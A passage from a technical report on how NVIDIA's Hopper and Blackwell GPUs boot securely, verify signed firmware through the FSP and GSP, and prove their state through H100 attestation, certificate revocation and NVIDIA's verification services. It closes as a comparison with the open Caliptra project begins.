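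The damage from a compromised partition depends on what that partition is allowed to do. If it manages the GPU's memory, the attacker can do so too, even if the kernel works perfectly.

### What NVIDIA proves with SPARK

NVIDIA has written at least part of its kernel and boot code in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language. Programmers can give each function a contract, with a precondition that must be true when the function starts and a postcondition that must be true when it ends. A tool then tries to prove that the code meets its contracts for every possible input, whereas ordinary tests check only selected inputs.

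Engineers can aim for two levels of proof. The lower level shows that the program has no run-time errors. For example, if the code reads element *i* of a list with *n* elements numbered from zero, the tool must prove that 0 ≤ *i* < *n* for every value *i* could take. This rules out reading or writing past the end of the list, a common source of security flaws in C. The higher level, functional verification, shows that the code meets its specification.

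In AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*, NVIDIA's James Xu says the absence of run-time errors was a main reason for choosing SPARK, and that about 70% of common vulnerabilities "simply can't occur" in it. His colleague Cameron Buschardt needed functional verification for an embedded operating system, and calls his first attempts to prove complex algorithms "disastrous". Xu's figure is an endorsement rather than a measurement, since AdaCore sells SPARK tools and published these interviews as a customer case study.

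NVIDIA started using SPARK with a trial in late 2018. In three months, a small team converted nearly all the code of two applications from C to SPARK. One of them served as the root of trust for code on several other security processors. By the second quarter of 2022, NVIDIA had more than fifty developers trained in SPARK, up from five, and had used it for firmware authentication, portions of boot ROMs and formally verified components of an isolation kernel.

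Later accounts are less careful. Conference Intel calls the whole separation kernel formally verified, and Security Point Break says NVIDIA writes both the kernel and the boot ROM in SPARK. NVIDIA may have extended its use of SPARK since 2022. But code written in SPARK may have only the lower level of proof, so using SPARK doesn't by itself show that the kernel isolates partitions correctly.

Even a complete functional proof depends on the specification. Suppose a contract requires boot code to accept an image only if its signature is valid, but omits the minimum version number. The tool could prove the code correct, and the chip would still accept an old release with a known flaw.

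A proof also assumes that the processor carries out every instruction as specified. Zabrocki and Matrosov found the ambiguity they reported in 2021 while trying to attack NVIDIA firmware written in SPARK. Moy recounts in *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* that they ended up attacking the RISC-V instruction set instead.

Proofs also cover only the SPARK code. In AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025), Mitic explains that when SPARK code calls a function written in C or assembly language, the tool can prove that the preconditions hold at the call, but engineers have to test the result because the other code comes with no guarantees. A proof about the kernel does not cover the much larger firmware running in its partitions.

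### What "open" means for an NVIDIA security processor

RISC-V is an open instruction set, but a company that builds a processor with it doesn't have to publish the design, so outsiders can't necessarily inspect the processor. Zabrocki and Mitic call NVIDIA's architecture "proprietary".

| Layer | What it determines | What is public for NVIDIA's cores |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | Which instructions exist and what they must do | The RISC-V standard, including the NVIDIA extensions that became part of it |
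| Core design | How the circuits carry out those instructions | An outline of features and performance |
| Boot ROM | Which code the processor accepts first | General descriptions, apparently without source code |
| Firmware | What the processor does once it is running | Signed files such as GSP-RM, without their source code |

Even the first layer is only partly open. TechSpot reports that NVIDIA's cores have more than 20 custom extensions. One of these, pointer masking, has become a public standard, but others, such as the 2 kB memory unit, are specific to NVIDIA.

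RISC-V's open instruction set makes firmware easier to analyze, but only for someone who has an unencrypted copy. Standard tools can turn that copy into readable instructions, whereas outsiders had to work out much of Falcon's instruction set themselves.

Researchers can also test a closed processor from the outside. *How Secure Are Commercial RISC-V CPUs?*, a 2026 FOSDEM talk, describes a comparison of eight commercial processors from three vendors. The researchers found that on one of them, T-Head's C910, an unprivileged program could write directly to physical memory, despite the isolation that should have prevented it. The flaw was in T-Head's implementation of the public RISC-V standard. Such tests require researchers to run their own programs on the processor, which the signature checks on NVIDIA's security processors are meant to prevent.

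Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, studied confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs. They list proprietary components and undocumented functions among the obstacles to verifying the company's security claims.

NVIDIA discloses some of the interfaces to its closed components. The Linux kernel documentation gives the exact layout of the messages a driver exchanges with the FSP, which starts the boot process on Hopper and Blackwell. A developer can use this to write a working driver but cannot tell from it whether the FSP also responds to undocumented commands. Checking that would require the FSP's firmware and boot ROM, as well as evidence that the chip matches the published design. By contrast, MacDonald and colleagues could search Caliptra and OpenTitan for bugs because those projects publish their code.

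## NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs: one processor starts the chain

NVIDIA introduced the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, in 2022 and the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, in 2024. On Ampere, the driver had to take the GPU through several rounds of verification on different Falcons. On most of the newer GPUs, the driver sends one message to the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) and waits for a response.

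The FSP's firmware is closed, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues studied the H100 for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by recording what NVIDIA's driver sent to the chip and comparing it with the company's patents, papers and talks.

### From power-on to a running GPU

The FSP is a RISC-V microcontroller inside the GPU. It starts as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the host's CPU. It first runs code from its boot ROM, which authenticates the FSP's replaceable firmware. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the FSP has finished its own secure boot by the time the driver loads. In driver code from NVIDIA (2026), the driver still checks this by reading a status register every 10 milliseconds, and gives up after five seconds.

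The driver also prepares two images for the GSP, the processor that manages the GPU. One is the main firmware, GSP-RM, and the other is a loader, GSP-FMC. According to Gu and colleagues, on the H100 the driver extracts both from its own files, copies them into unprotected host memory and calculates how much GPU memory the firmware will need. Anyone who controls the host can change the images at this point, so the GPU has to treat them as untrusted.

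The driver then sends the Chain of Trust message, which gives the FSP the address of the GSP-FMC and the data needed to verify it. The FSP copies the image and verifies its signature. If verification succeeds, the GSP-FMC starts. It reserves a region of GPU memory, copies GSP-RM there, verifies GSP-RM and directs the GSP to the first instruction.

Gu and colleagues give two versions of that last check. In one passage the FSP verifies both images, while in a later, more detailed one the GSP-FMC verifies GSP-RM. The kernel documentation and the message both support the second version, since the message carries a signature for the GSP-FMC but none for GSP-RM.

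The FSP returns a response indicating success or an error code, and the driver stops if the code isn't zero or if the response is for a different command. After a success, the driver still has to wait until the GSP leaves a state that NVIDIA (2026) calls "lockdown" in another version of the code.

If this stage fails, the host can sometimes detect the GPU but not use it. In *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Dell 1028:204B*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user described a Blackwell workstation card whose GSP would not initialise. Linux detected the card, which could drive a display during start-up, but NVIDIA's management tool found no device. The fault appeared in two very different computers and with several driver versions. Its cause is unclear, and from the outside a hardware defect could look much like a rejected signature.

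NVIDIA's engineers don't use the abbreviations consistently. The kernel documentation expands FMC as "Falcon Microcontroller", but Gu and colleagues expand it as "First Mutable Code", the first code in a boot sequence that the manufacturer can still change. Their version fits better because the FMC is a signed file, not a microcontroller. In a driver patch, NVIDIA's John Hubbard (2026) described the FSP as the Falcon that runs the FMC firmware, but Gu and colleagues place the GSP-FMC in the GSP's own start-up. Hubbard may have called the FSP a Falcon because NVIDIA kept the Falcon's interface when it changed the core inside. In another patch, he expanded FSP as "Firmware System Processor", while the kernel documentation has "Foundation Security Processor".

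### Whether SEC2 still helps to start the GSP

Sources also disagree about whether SEC2, the security engine that ran Booter on Ampere, can help start Blackwell GPUs. According to the kernel documentation and comments in NVIDIA's code for Nova, the new Linux driver, SEC2 plays no part in starting Hopper or Blackwell GPUs. But Gu and colleagues analysed NVIDIA's own driver and concluded that, from Blackwell on, the GSP can also start through SEC2, by a process much like the FSP's.

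Both accounts may be right, but about different chips. In *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, the owner of a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with a Blackwell GPU, posted an error log after the GPU stopped working. The log shows that NVIDIA's driver tried to start the GSP through SEC2 on a chip labelled GB20B, but stopped when SEC2 didn't complete its secure boot in time. Hubbard (2025), in an email about Nova's FSP code, discussed two other chips, the Hopper GH100 and the Blackwell GB202. One user's log is weak evidence about a whole product line, but the name of the function that failed comes from NVIDIA's driver, so at least one Blackwell chip appears to start its GSP without the FSP's message.

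On the H100, SEC2 decrypts and checks data from the host when the GPU is in confidential computing mode, which protects a cloud customer's work from the cloud provider. According to an answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, SEC2 comes last in the H100's chain of trust, after the FSP and the GSP. Gu and colleagues attribute the answer to an NVIDIA engineer.

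### Inside the Chain of Trust message

The message starts with two header words of 32 bits each. A payload follows, whose layout NVIDIA's driver code defines field by field.

| Field | Size in bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol version and payload size | 4 | Tell the FSP how to read the rest |
| Address of the GSP-FMC | 8 | Shows where in host memory the image is |
| Locations and sizes for runtime data | 24 | Set aside memory for the Firmware Runtime Services |
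| SHA-384 hash | 48 | Identifies the image |
| RSA-3K public key | Up to 384 | Verifies the signature |
| RSA-3K signature | Up to 384 | Shows who approved the image |
| Address of the GSP's start-up settings | 8 | Gives the GSP what it needs to begin |

The message is 868 bytes with its headers, and the hash, key and signature take up 816 of those. RSA-3K means RSA with keys of 3,072 bits, or 384 bytes. The protocol version is 1 on Hopper and 2 on Blackwell, and Hubbard noted that the signature size also differs. Later code always reserves 384 bytes and fills any unused space with zeros.

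On Ampere, the driver had to run FWSEC a second time to create a protected region for the runtime data. On Hopper and Blackwell, the driver only specifies the region's size and its offset back from the end of the GPU's memory. When the GPU resumes from suspension, the driver sends zero for both.

The first header word belongs to the Management Component Transport Protocol, a standard for messages between the parts of a computer. Bit 31 marks the start of a message and bit 30 marks the end, so a message that fits in one packet sets both. The second word identifies the type of message. Engineers write it in hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four bits and "0x" marks the notation:

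- Bits 0 to 6 hold 0x7e, for a message in a format that a PCI device's vendor has defined.
- Bits 8 to 23 hold 0x10de, NVIDIA's number as a PCI vendor.
- Bits 24 to 31 hold 0x14, for Chain of Trust.

Moving each value to its place and adding them gives

0x14 × 2<sup>24</sup> + 0x10de × 2<sup>8</sup> + 0x7e = 0x1410de7e.

The three parts remain visible in the result as 14, 10de and 7e. If the first part is 13 instead, the message concerns the GPU's settings, and if it is 15, it is a reply from the FSP.

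Nothing in these headers is secret, and anyone who controls the host can compose a correct message, so the protection has to come from the signature check.

### What the FSP might compare the key with

As with any signed firmware, the FSP has to hash its own copy of the image and confirm that the public key is NVIDIA's. The kernel documentation doesn't mention either step. It says only that the FSP verifies the signature against the public key and hash in the message.

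The host supplies everything in that message. The code that loads the firmware file reads the hash, the key and the signature from the same file as the image (NVIDIA, 2026). Another version of the code uses a different file format but still reads the key and signature from the file (NVIDIA, 2026).

The fixed value used to authenticate the key must therefore come from inside the GPU. It could be in the boot ROM, in fuses or in the FSP's own firmware, which the boot ROM has already verified. Neither the kernel documentation nor the driver code identifies it.

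NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2023; revised August 2025) mentions a key fused into the GPU, but describes it as a way to prove the GPU's identity. The company's conference slides, *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), list public-key authentication of firmware among Hopper's features. They also mention fuses for several security settings, but not one for the signing key.

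According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA designed the GPU to run only firmware with NVIDIA's signature and to prevent, in hardware, any change to loaded firmware until the next reset. The chip almost certainly has a fixed value to compare the signature-checking key with, because it could not enforce the signature requirement otherwise. The location of that value would matter if someone stole the signing key, because NVIDIA might be able to revoke a key through fuses but not one fixed in the boot ROM.

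### A second root of trust on some boards

On some boards, a separate controller beside the GPU, Microchip's CEC1736, starts and checks its own firmware before the FSP does. NVIDIA calls this controller the external root of trust and the FSP the internal one. Some Ampere boards carried the related CEC1712. The forum answer includes the words "if present" when describing the controller on Hopper, so some Hopper boards may not have one.

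The external controller manages the board's flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. It reads the FSP's firmware from this memory, authenticates it and loads it. The FSP's boot ROM then authenticates the firmware again. One questioner asked why NVIDIA needed the controller when the FSP could do the job. The answer was that the controller also guards updates to the flash memory, so it made sense for it to read and check the contents too. The controller can also report on itself and the flash memory through a separate channel independent of the host.

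The engineer considered the external controller the more fundamental of the two because it starts first. But the number of checks matters more than their order to an attacker trying to run altered firmware. An attacker who got past the controller on the board would still have to get past the boot ROM's check inside the GPU. A board without the controller has only the boot ROM's check, and the forum answer doesn't explain what protects updates to the flash memory on such a board.

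The second check also adds a way for startup to fail. If either the controller or the boot ROM rejects the FSP's firmware, neither the FSP nor the GSP can finish starting.

### Firmware on the board and firmware in the driver

A Hopper or Blackwell GPU gets its firmware from two places. The FSP's firmware and the video BIOS come from flash memory on the board. The GSP-FMC and GSP-RM come with the driver, which has to supply them each time the GPU starts.

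| Firmware | Where it is kept | Who installs it | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSP firmware | Flash memory on the board | The server's operator | The external controller, if there is one, and then the FSP's boot ROM |
| GSP-FMC | The driver's files | Whoever installs the driver | The FSP |
| GSP-RM | The driver's files | Whoever installs the driver | The GSP-FMC |

Operators can update board firmware through the host or through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server's motherboard. The BMC has its own network connection, and technicians use it to maintain the server without going through the operating system. For servers with several Hopper GPUs on one HGX board, NVIDIA numbers this firmware separately, for example as HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0.

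Driver firmware is easier to replace. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA usually bundles both GSP images with its driver releases, so a new driver can bring new GSP firmware without any change to the board. They tested on one server, whose H100s had video BIOS version 96.00.61.00.01, using two virtual machines, one with driver 550.54.15 and the other with 570.86.15.

The two kinds of firmware still have to be compatible. NVIDIA's *580trd1 trusted computing solutions release notes* give minimum video BIOS versions for using Hopper GPUs in confidential computing mode. The H100 and H200 need a version from Hopper firmware 1.8.0, while the H20 and H800, which NVIDIA made for China, have their own minimum versions.

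In a cloud, the customer and the provider may each install one of the two kinds of firmware. When a provider assigns a whole GPU to one customer's virtual machine, NVIDIA's driver runs inside that machine and supplies the GSP-FMC and GSP-RM, while the provider maintains the firmware on the board. Neither can substitute their own firmware, because both kinds need NVIDIA's signature, but each can choose which of NVIDIA's releases to offer the GPU.

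NVIDIA controls what either of them can install, but under both arrangements someone with access to the server has to install it. A new NVIDIA-signed release that restricted the GPU would have no effect on a server whose operator kept the old firmware, unless that firmware already contained a condition that stopped it.

### Encryption and protection against old firmware

NVIDIA's documents are clear that the firmware is signed, but much less clear that any of it is encrypted. The FSP's firmware, the GSP-FMC and GSP-RM must all pass an authentication check. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list "Encrypted Firmware" as a separate feature of Hopper, and NVIDIA traces that feature back to Turing and Ampere, but neither account identifies an encrypted image.

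The Linux driver copies the GSP-FMC from its file into memory without decrypting it. If the image is encrypted, the GPU must decrypt it internally, where the process isn't visible to the driver. So nobody can tell from these documents which of the three images are encrypted and which are only signed.

There is better evidence that the GPU can reject old firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur count software rollback among the attacks that confidential computing mode should withstand. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list firmware revocation as a Hopper feature and mention fuses that control "microcode revocation" (microcode is NVIDIA's word for some of its firmware). This probably means that NVIDIA can have a chip burn fuses to permanently block certain old releases. The slides don't explain who can trigger this, which images it covers or how often NVIDIA has done it.

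This matters most for driver firmware, because an administrator can reinstall an old driver in minutes. The version field in the Chain of Trust message refers to the protocol, and no other field gives the firmware version. To check that version, the FSP would have to find it in the signed image.

NVIDIA's advice on board firmware is similarly hard to interpret. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that for operators who use the company's confidential computing features with HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later, returning to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". That could mean that the hardware refuses the older version, or that the hardware would accept it but NVIDIA won't help with any resulting problems.

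### Settings that change without new firmware

The FSP also keeps settings that an operator can change through the Product Reconfiguration Control (PRC) protocol without installing anything. The kernel documentation calls each setting a "knob" and gives four examples: sharing the GPU between virtual machines (vGPU mode), memory error correction, confidential computing, and the configuration of NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs.

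Every knob has an active value, which applies until the GPU next starts, and a persistent value, which is stored on the board in the InfoROM and takes effect at later starts.

Before it loads any GSP firmware, Nova uses the protocol to check whether vGPU mode is on. It sends a message of type 0x13 with a read command (0x0c), a flag for the active value and the knob number (0x29). The FSP returns 0 for off or 1 for on.

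Nova's code defines only a read command. The kernel documentation describes PRC as a way to modify settings too, but doesn't give the write command or state who may use it. The clearest public evidence concerns confidential computing mode, which either the host or the BMC can turn on or off, according to NVIDIA. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud add that the new mode is written to memory on the board and that the host then has to reset the GPU. Neither account mentions a signature from NVIDIA, so an operator can apparently make this change without NVIDIA's approval.

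The white paper seems to conflict with this. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that commands from the host can't gain "permanent administrative access to the GPU". In that passage, they are concerned about a malicious cloud customer who might leave a GPU unusable for the next customer. Perhaps the restriction applies to the customer's virtual machine and not to the provider's own software, or covers settings more dangerous than the choice of mode. The white paper doesn't define "permanent administrative access".

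Confidential computing mode closes most of the H100's controls to the host. Gu and colleagues tried to read every position in the GPU's 16 MB window of control registers, first in normal mode and then in confidential computing mode. The share of positions that returned a value other than zero or an error fell from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 positions. The researchers could not find out what the remaining controls do.

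None of the four documented knobs disables the chip, but each knob is identified by a one-byte number, so there could be up to 256. Ruling out a knob that disables the chip would require public documentation of any others.

Some of the documented settings could still make a GPU useless for a particular job. Confidential computing needs a CPU with matching features, so turning it on in an unsuitable server might keep the GPU from working there until someone turned the setting off. A bad NVLink configuration could presumably stop several GPUs from training a model together. Settings can have a larger effect when the firmware is faulty. NVIDIA warns in its compatibility matrix that a fault in HGX Hopper firmware 1.6.0 could make a GPU disappear from the host during start-up in Protected PCIe, a confidential computing mode. NVIDIA's remedy was to use version 1.7.0.

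Someone who can change a setting can usually change it back, but a blown fuse is permanent. An intruder who took over the BMC might be able to switch confidential computing on or off, but would hardly need a hidden setting to stop the GPU, because the BMC also controls the server's power.

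## The H100's attestation: proving to a distant party what firmware is running

A customer who rents an H100 in someone else's data centre can't watch the FSP check the firmware. The provider might have installed an old release, left a debugging mode on or substituted a different device. Attestation lets the customer check for these problems remotely, by using a program called the verifier to compare the GPU's signed report with values NVIDIA has published.

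### What confidential computing protects

NVIDIA built this attestation for confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data secret from the server's owner even while a program uses it. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host's operating system. The GPU sets aside a protected region of its own memory, and the customer's data travels between the CPU and GPU only in encrypted form. The GPU must decrypt the data to compute with it, so the customer depends on the GPU's firmware to block outside access to that region. Blackwell GPUs can also encrypt traffic between GPUs, which keeps prompts, generated text and model weights protected end to end, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

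### Two keys and five certificates

The verifier first chooses a nonce, a 32-byte number that it uses only once, and sends it to the GPU through the driver. The GPU includes the nonce in the report it signs, so the provider can't answer with a report saved before the firmware changed.

Two key pairs stand behind that signature. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a device identity key into the GPU's fuses. Every chip has a different one, and nobody can change it afterwards. The GPU doesn't sign reports with this key. Each time it starts, it derives a separate attestation key from its fused secret and from measurements, or hashes, of its firmware:

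attestation key = Derive(fused secret, firmware measurements)

The GPU then uses the identity key to certify the new attestation key. *EnclaveX* (2026), a study of confidential AI on CPUs and GPUs, gives much the same account as Gu and colleagues. If the measured firmware changes, so does the attestation key, which means a GPU running altered firmware can't keep signing with the approved version's key. Gu and colleagues refer to "specific firmware measurements", so some firmware images may not affect the key.

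Sources disagree about which engine inside the GPU handles attestation. It is SEC2 in NVIDIA's patents and the FSP in a talk by the company's engineers. In a question on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user describes the driver requesting the signed measurements from the GSP. Gu and colleagues see no security difference between attestation by the FSP or by SEC2, because users have to trust both anyway.

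A public key doesn't show who made the chip, so the verifier also needs certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular key belongs to a particular device or organisation. The H100 has five, and the key in each one after the first verifies the signature on the one before it.

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Key that signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU | The GPU's identity key |
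| Device identity | The GPU | The provisioner's key |
| Provisioner | The driver | The key for the GPU model |
| Model | The driver | NVIDIA's root key |
| Root | The driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy | NVIDIA's root key |

Without the substitution in the last row, a compromised driver could supply a complete false chain ending in a false root. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, the check also fails if the chain doesn't contain exactly five certificates.

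The verifier then uses a standard method, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), to check with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. The signed answer for each certificate is "good", "revoked" or "unknown". In the example in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* from September 2024, an answer is valid for one day. The service has covered H100s since July 2023.

### The report and its reference values

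The attestation report contains 64 records. Each holds the hash of one measured component, along with its size and format. A separate block identifies the driver and the video BIOS.

Besides firmware, the measurements cover fixed hardware settings, the state of the hardware after initialisation, settings that can change while the GPU runs, and the microcode that the driver loads, according to NVIDIA. The attestation report also shows when the GPU is in a mode called CC DevTools, which turns on the GPU's performance counters for developers, according to an article by NVIDIA engineers in ACM Queue. Confidential mode normally turns these counters off because someone could use them to infer what a customer's program is doing.

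The verifier needs expected values to compare with the reported hashes, so NVIDIA produces a file of them, called a Reference Integrity Manifest, when it builds each driver and each video BIOS. The verifier reads the two version identifiers in the report, downloads the matching files and checks their signatures. Each file has its own certificate chain, which NVIDIA can also revoke. The verifier then compares the 64 records with the allowed values in the files. If everything matches, the user can set the GPU to "ready" and begin work.

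A match shows that the GPU has loaded the firmware NVIDIA released, but not what that firmware does. The source code is closed, so a customer can't build the firmware independently and check whether the hash matches.

### What changes when someone alters one image

Suppose an attacker alters a firmware image *m* to make *m′*. Normally the signature check rejects *m′* during start-up, so the GPU never produces a report. Attestation becomes useful if the attacker gets past that check. Suppose also that the image's hash belongs in record 12, an arbitrary number, and that the altered image cannot control the measuring or signing.

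The record now contains *H*(*m′*), while NVIDIA's file still contains *H*(*m*). NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the separate results a verifier returns, most of which would look normal.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The nonce is the one the verifier sent | Pass |
| The GPU's certificates are valid and unrevoked | Pass |
| The signature on the report is valid | Pass |
| NVIDIA's reference files are genuine | Pass |
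| The measurements match | Fail, at record 12 |
| Overall result | Fail |

The GPU is still a genuine H100, and its report is accurate. If the attacker edits record 12 to restore the old hash, the signature no longer verifies. If the attacker sends an old report, the nonce doesn't match. If the attestation key depends on the altered image, the GPU also needs a new attestation certificate. The verifier compares the firmware identity in that certificate with the one in the report, so it can detect when an attacker pairs the new report with the old certificate.

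If the firmware is an old release signed by NVIDIA, all the measurements match, because NVIDIA published reference values for it at the time. To make verifiers reject it, NVIDIA can revoke the certificate for that version's reference file. The fix in the troubleshooting guide is then to move to a version that NVIDIA hasn't revoked. The customer can also set a minimum version, because the attestation results include the version numbers. Attestation can therefore expose a rollback even on a chip that would accept the old firmware.

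Attestation does not protect against NVIDIA itself. If the company signed a firmware release with a hidden function, perhaps on a government's orders, it could publish matching reference values and the GPU would pass every check.

The verifier can withhold something the GPU's user needs, usually a decryption key, but it can't repair the GPU or turn it off. In NVIDIA's documentation, a verifier examines the evidence and releases a secret only if the result satisfies the customer's policy. The secret might unlock an encrypted software image. The owner of an AI model could protect its weights in the same way.

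A GPU can fail the comparison without having been attacked. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by blowing fuses that permanently disable faulty memory channels. The repair changes the hardware measurements, and drivers older than 550.127.05 didn't recognise the new values. NVIDIA warned that repaired GPUs could fail attestation even though they worked normally. If a GPU keeps failing with supported versions and debugging turned off, the troubleshooting guide advises the user to stop using the system and find a replacement.

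### Watching the H100 from outside

In a study presented at the machine-learning systems conference MLSys in 2026, Gu and colleagues also tested how well confidential mode works in practice. Their server had two 84-core AMD processors and eight 80 GB H100s. Confidential computing on that server didn't support several GPUs at once, so they gave each test virtual machine a single H100.

Because the firmware is closed, the researchers added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers. For the closed parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, they loaded modified libraries that recorded events from outside. This method shows what goes into the GPU and what comes out, but they had to infer what happens in between. They acknowledge this in several places, including where they conclude that SEC2 handles attestation.

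Their scan of the GPU's control registers tested a firewall called the BAR0 decoupler. In confidential mode, the firewall blocks the host from most registers but leaves a limited set open so the host can still manage the GPU. The scanning program simulated an intruder on the host and read the registers' address window four bytes at a time, making about 4.2 million reads in each mode.

| What the read returned | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
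|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| A value other than zero | 7.94% (about 333,000 fields) | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The scan supports NVIDIA's claim that the firewall hides most registers, but it can't fully list those that remain open. A zero might come from a blocked register, an unused address, or an open register that contains zero. The program only read the fields, so the results don't show which of them a host could change. Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why the host needs them.

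Gu and colleagues also identified six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. On the route that carries commands to the GSP, encryption covers the contents of commands and replies but leaves most of their metadata readable on the host. Someone who controls the host could monitor command activity, and might be able to reorder commands or make the GPU skip or repeat some. The researchers describe this as a possible partial loss of integrity. They didn't report reading a customer's data or running altered firmware.

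The researchers could not assess the route CUDA uses to carry the customer's datasets, model weights and programs, because its software is closed. For the command route, they recommended encrypting the surrounding information as well. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team.

These weaknesses are in NVIDIA's own design, so a GPU that has them can still pass attestation. The reference values correspond to the approved firmware, including any flaws in it.

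Neither the researchers nor NVIDIA expects confidential mode to keep the GPU available. Gu and colleagues put availability outside the threat model, the list of attacks that a system is meant to withstand, and write that anyone who controls the host can deny service "at will". Nertney and Mandakolathur give the examples of cutting off a customer's network access or the GPU's power. Such an attack stops the customer's work, but the data should stay secret because the GPU destroys its session keys when it resets.

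### What revocation does to a chip

If someone extracted a GPU's identity key, NVIDIA could revoke that GPU's certificate. Verifiers that checked the revocation service would then reject the GPU. NVIDIA's system also recognises a certificate "hold", which produces a warning in the results. Under the general standard for certificates, the issuer can lift a hold, whereas an ordinary revocation is permanent.

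When NVIDIA revokes a GPU's certificate, the verifier can detect this by checking the certificate's status, but the GPU receives no command. In the published start-up sequence, the GPU checks the signatures on its firmware but doesn't check whether its own certificate has been revoked. A revoked H100 should therefore still start, load signed firmware and calculate at its usual speed. Similarly, the GPUs with repaired memory kept working after they failed attestation.

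Some descriptions of confidential mode suggest that revocation has a stronger effect. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that CUDA programs may run only after attestation succeeds. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. If the GPU itself enforced either rule, revocation could stop it from doing confidential work.

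The detailed accounts of the sequence make this unlikely. Nertney and Mandakolathur, like Gu and colleagues, describe the driver and the GPU agreeing on keys before attestation begins. Gu and colleagues write that after a successful result the user "can choose" to set the GPU to ready, so software in the virtual machine seems to make the decision. Whoever controls that machine could presumably set the GPU to ready without a successful check, and the server's operator could turn confidential mode off and use the GPU in ordinary mode.

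Revocation matters more to a holder who needs other people to trust the chip. A company that trains its own models on its own H100s could ignore it. A cloud provider that sells confidential computing could lose that business on every revoked GPU, and an AI developer might refuse to send model weights to those GPUs.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that runs customers' work on machines owned by strangers. A key service releases the key to each virtual machine's disk only after attestation succeeds, and other members of the network keep checking the machine while it runs. A GPU revoked after the key is released would probably fail one of these later checks. In a system that checks only at the start, the key would keep working.

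This arrangement gives NVIDIA the most power. It controls the root key, the reference values and the revocation service, so it can withdraw trust from one chip or from every chip that runs a particular firmware version. A government with power over NVIDIA could order it to revoke smuggled chips, for example, if someone could identify them. Customers have less power, but each can decide what a GPU must prove before receiving data. They can also ignore a revocation, since the GPU's signatures remain mathematically valid.

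Holders are less free to choose another authority. NVIDIA (2026) states that it doesn't support other issuers' attestation certificates for the separate root-of-trust controllers on its boards.

### Verification without NVIDIA's servers

*Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* describes an option in which software near the GPU only collects the evidence and NVIDIA's remote service does the comparison. "Most Secure" is NVIDIA's view of its own service, and a customer worried about NVIDIA might rank the options differently.

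With a local verifier, customers do the comparison on their own machines. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, this still relies on the company's online services for reference files and revocation status. Intel, which runs a competing verification service, says its local option removes the need to call NVIDIA's remote verifier each time but still gets all its supporting data from NVIDIA.

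NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a system for sites with no internet connection. It stores reference and revocation data on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it.

A verifier that already has the root certificate and the right reference files can check a report offline, but its revocation answers go out of date. If they last only a day, as in NVIDIA's example, an isolated site has to bring in new ones, accept old ones or treat its own GPUs as unverified. NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide lists failed connections to the company's services as a cause of failed attestation, so a network fault can block a GPU that has nothing wrong with it.

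NVIDIA also decides who may use the services. It announced that users would need an account and an access key from 15 August 2025. The terms of the free version (NVIDIA, 2025) allow research and development but not production use, and they guarantee no level of service. Commercial use requires a licence. By closing an account, NVIDIA could make attestation difficult for a customer's entire stock of GPUs without revoking any certificates. The chips would keep computing, and an outside party with its own account might still be able to verify them.

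Through these services, NVIDIA also collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity, so it can learn that a particular GPU is in use and get some indication of where the attestation request came from. NVIDIA says it deletes the data when it no longer needs them. A holder who never requests attestation leaves no such record. NVIDIA's newer location checks use the same identity keys.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes a way to identify a GPU without a key from the manufacturer. A program measures how long each of the GPU's processing units takes to reach different regions of memory and uses the pattern as a fingerprint. A customer can use it to check whether a rented GPU is still the same one, whether it belongs to the advertised class and roughly where it is. The fingerprint describes only the hardware, so a customer who wants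 to know which firmware is running still needs NVIDIA's keys and reference values.

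## Caliptra and other vendors' security processors

NVIDIA's customers know only what NVIDIA publishes about the FSP and what outsiders can infer. Caliptra is a public alternative, a small security block that a chipmaker can copy into its own CPU, GPU or storage controller. CHIPS Alliance, which runs the project, publishes the circuit design and the source code of the boot ROM and firmware. Microsoft says it established Caliptra in 2022 with AMD, Google and NVIDIA. All 36 people credited in the current specification come from those four companies.

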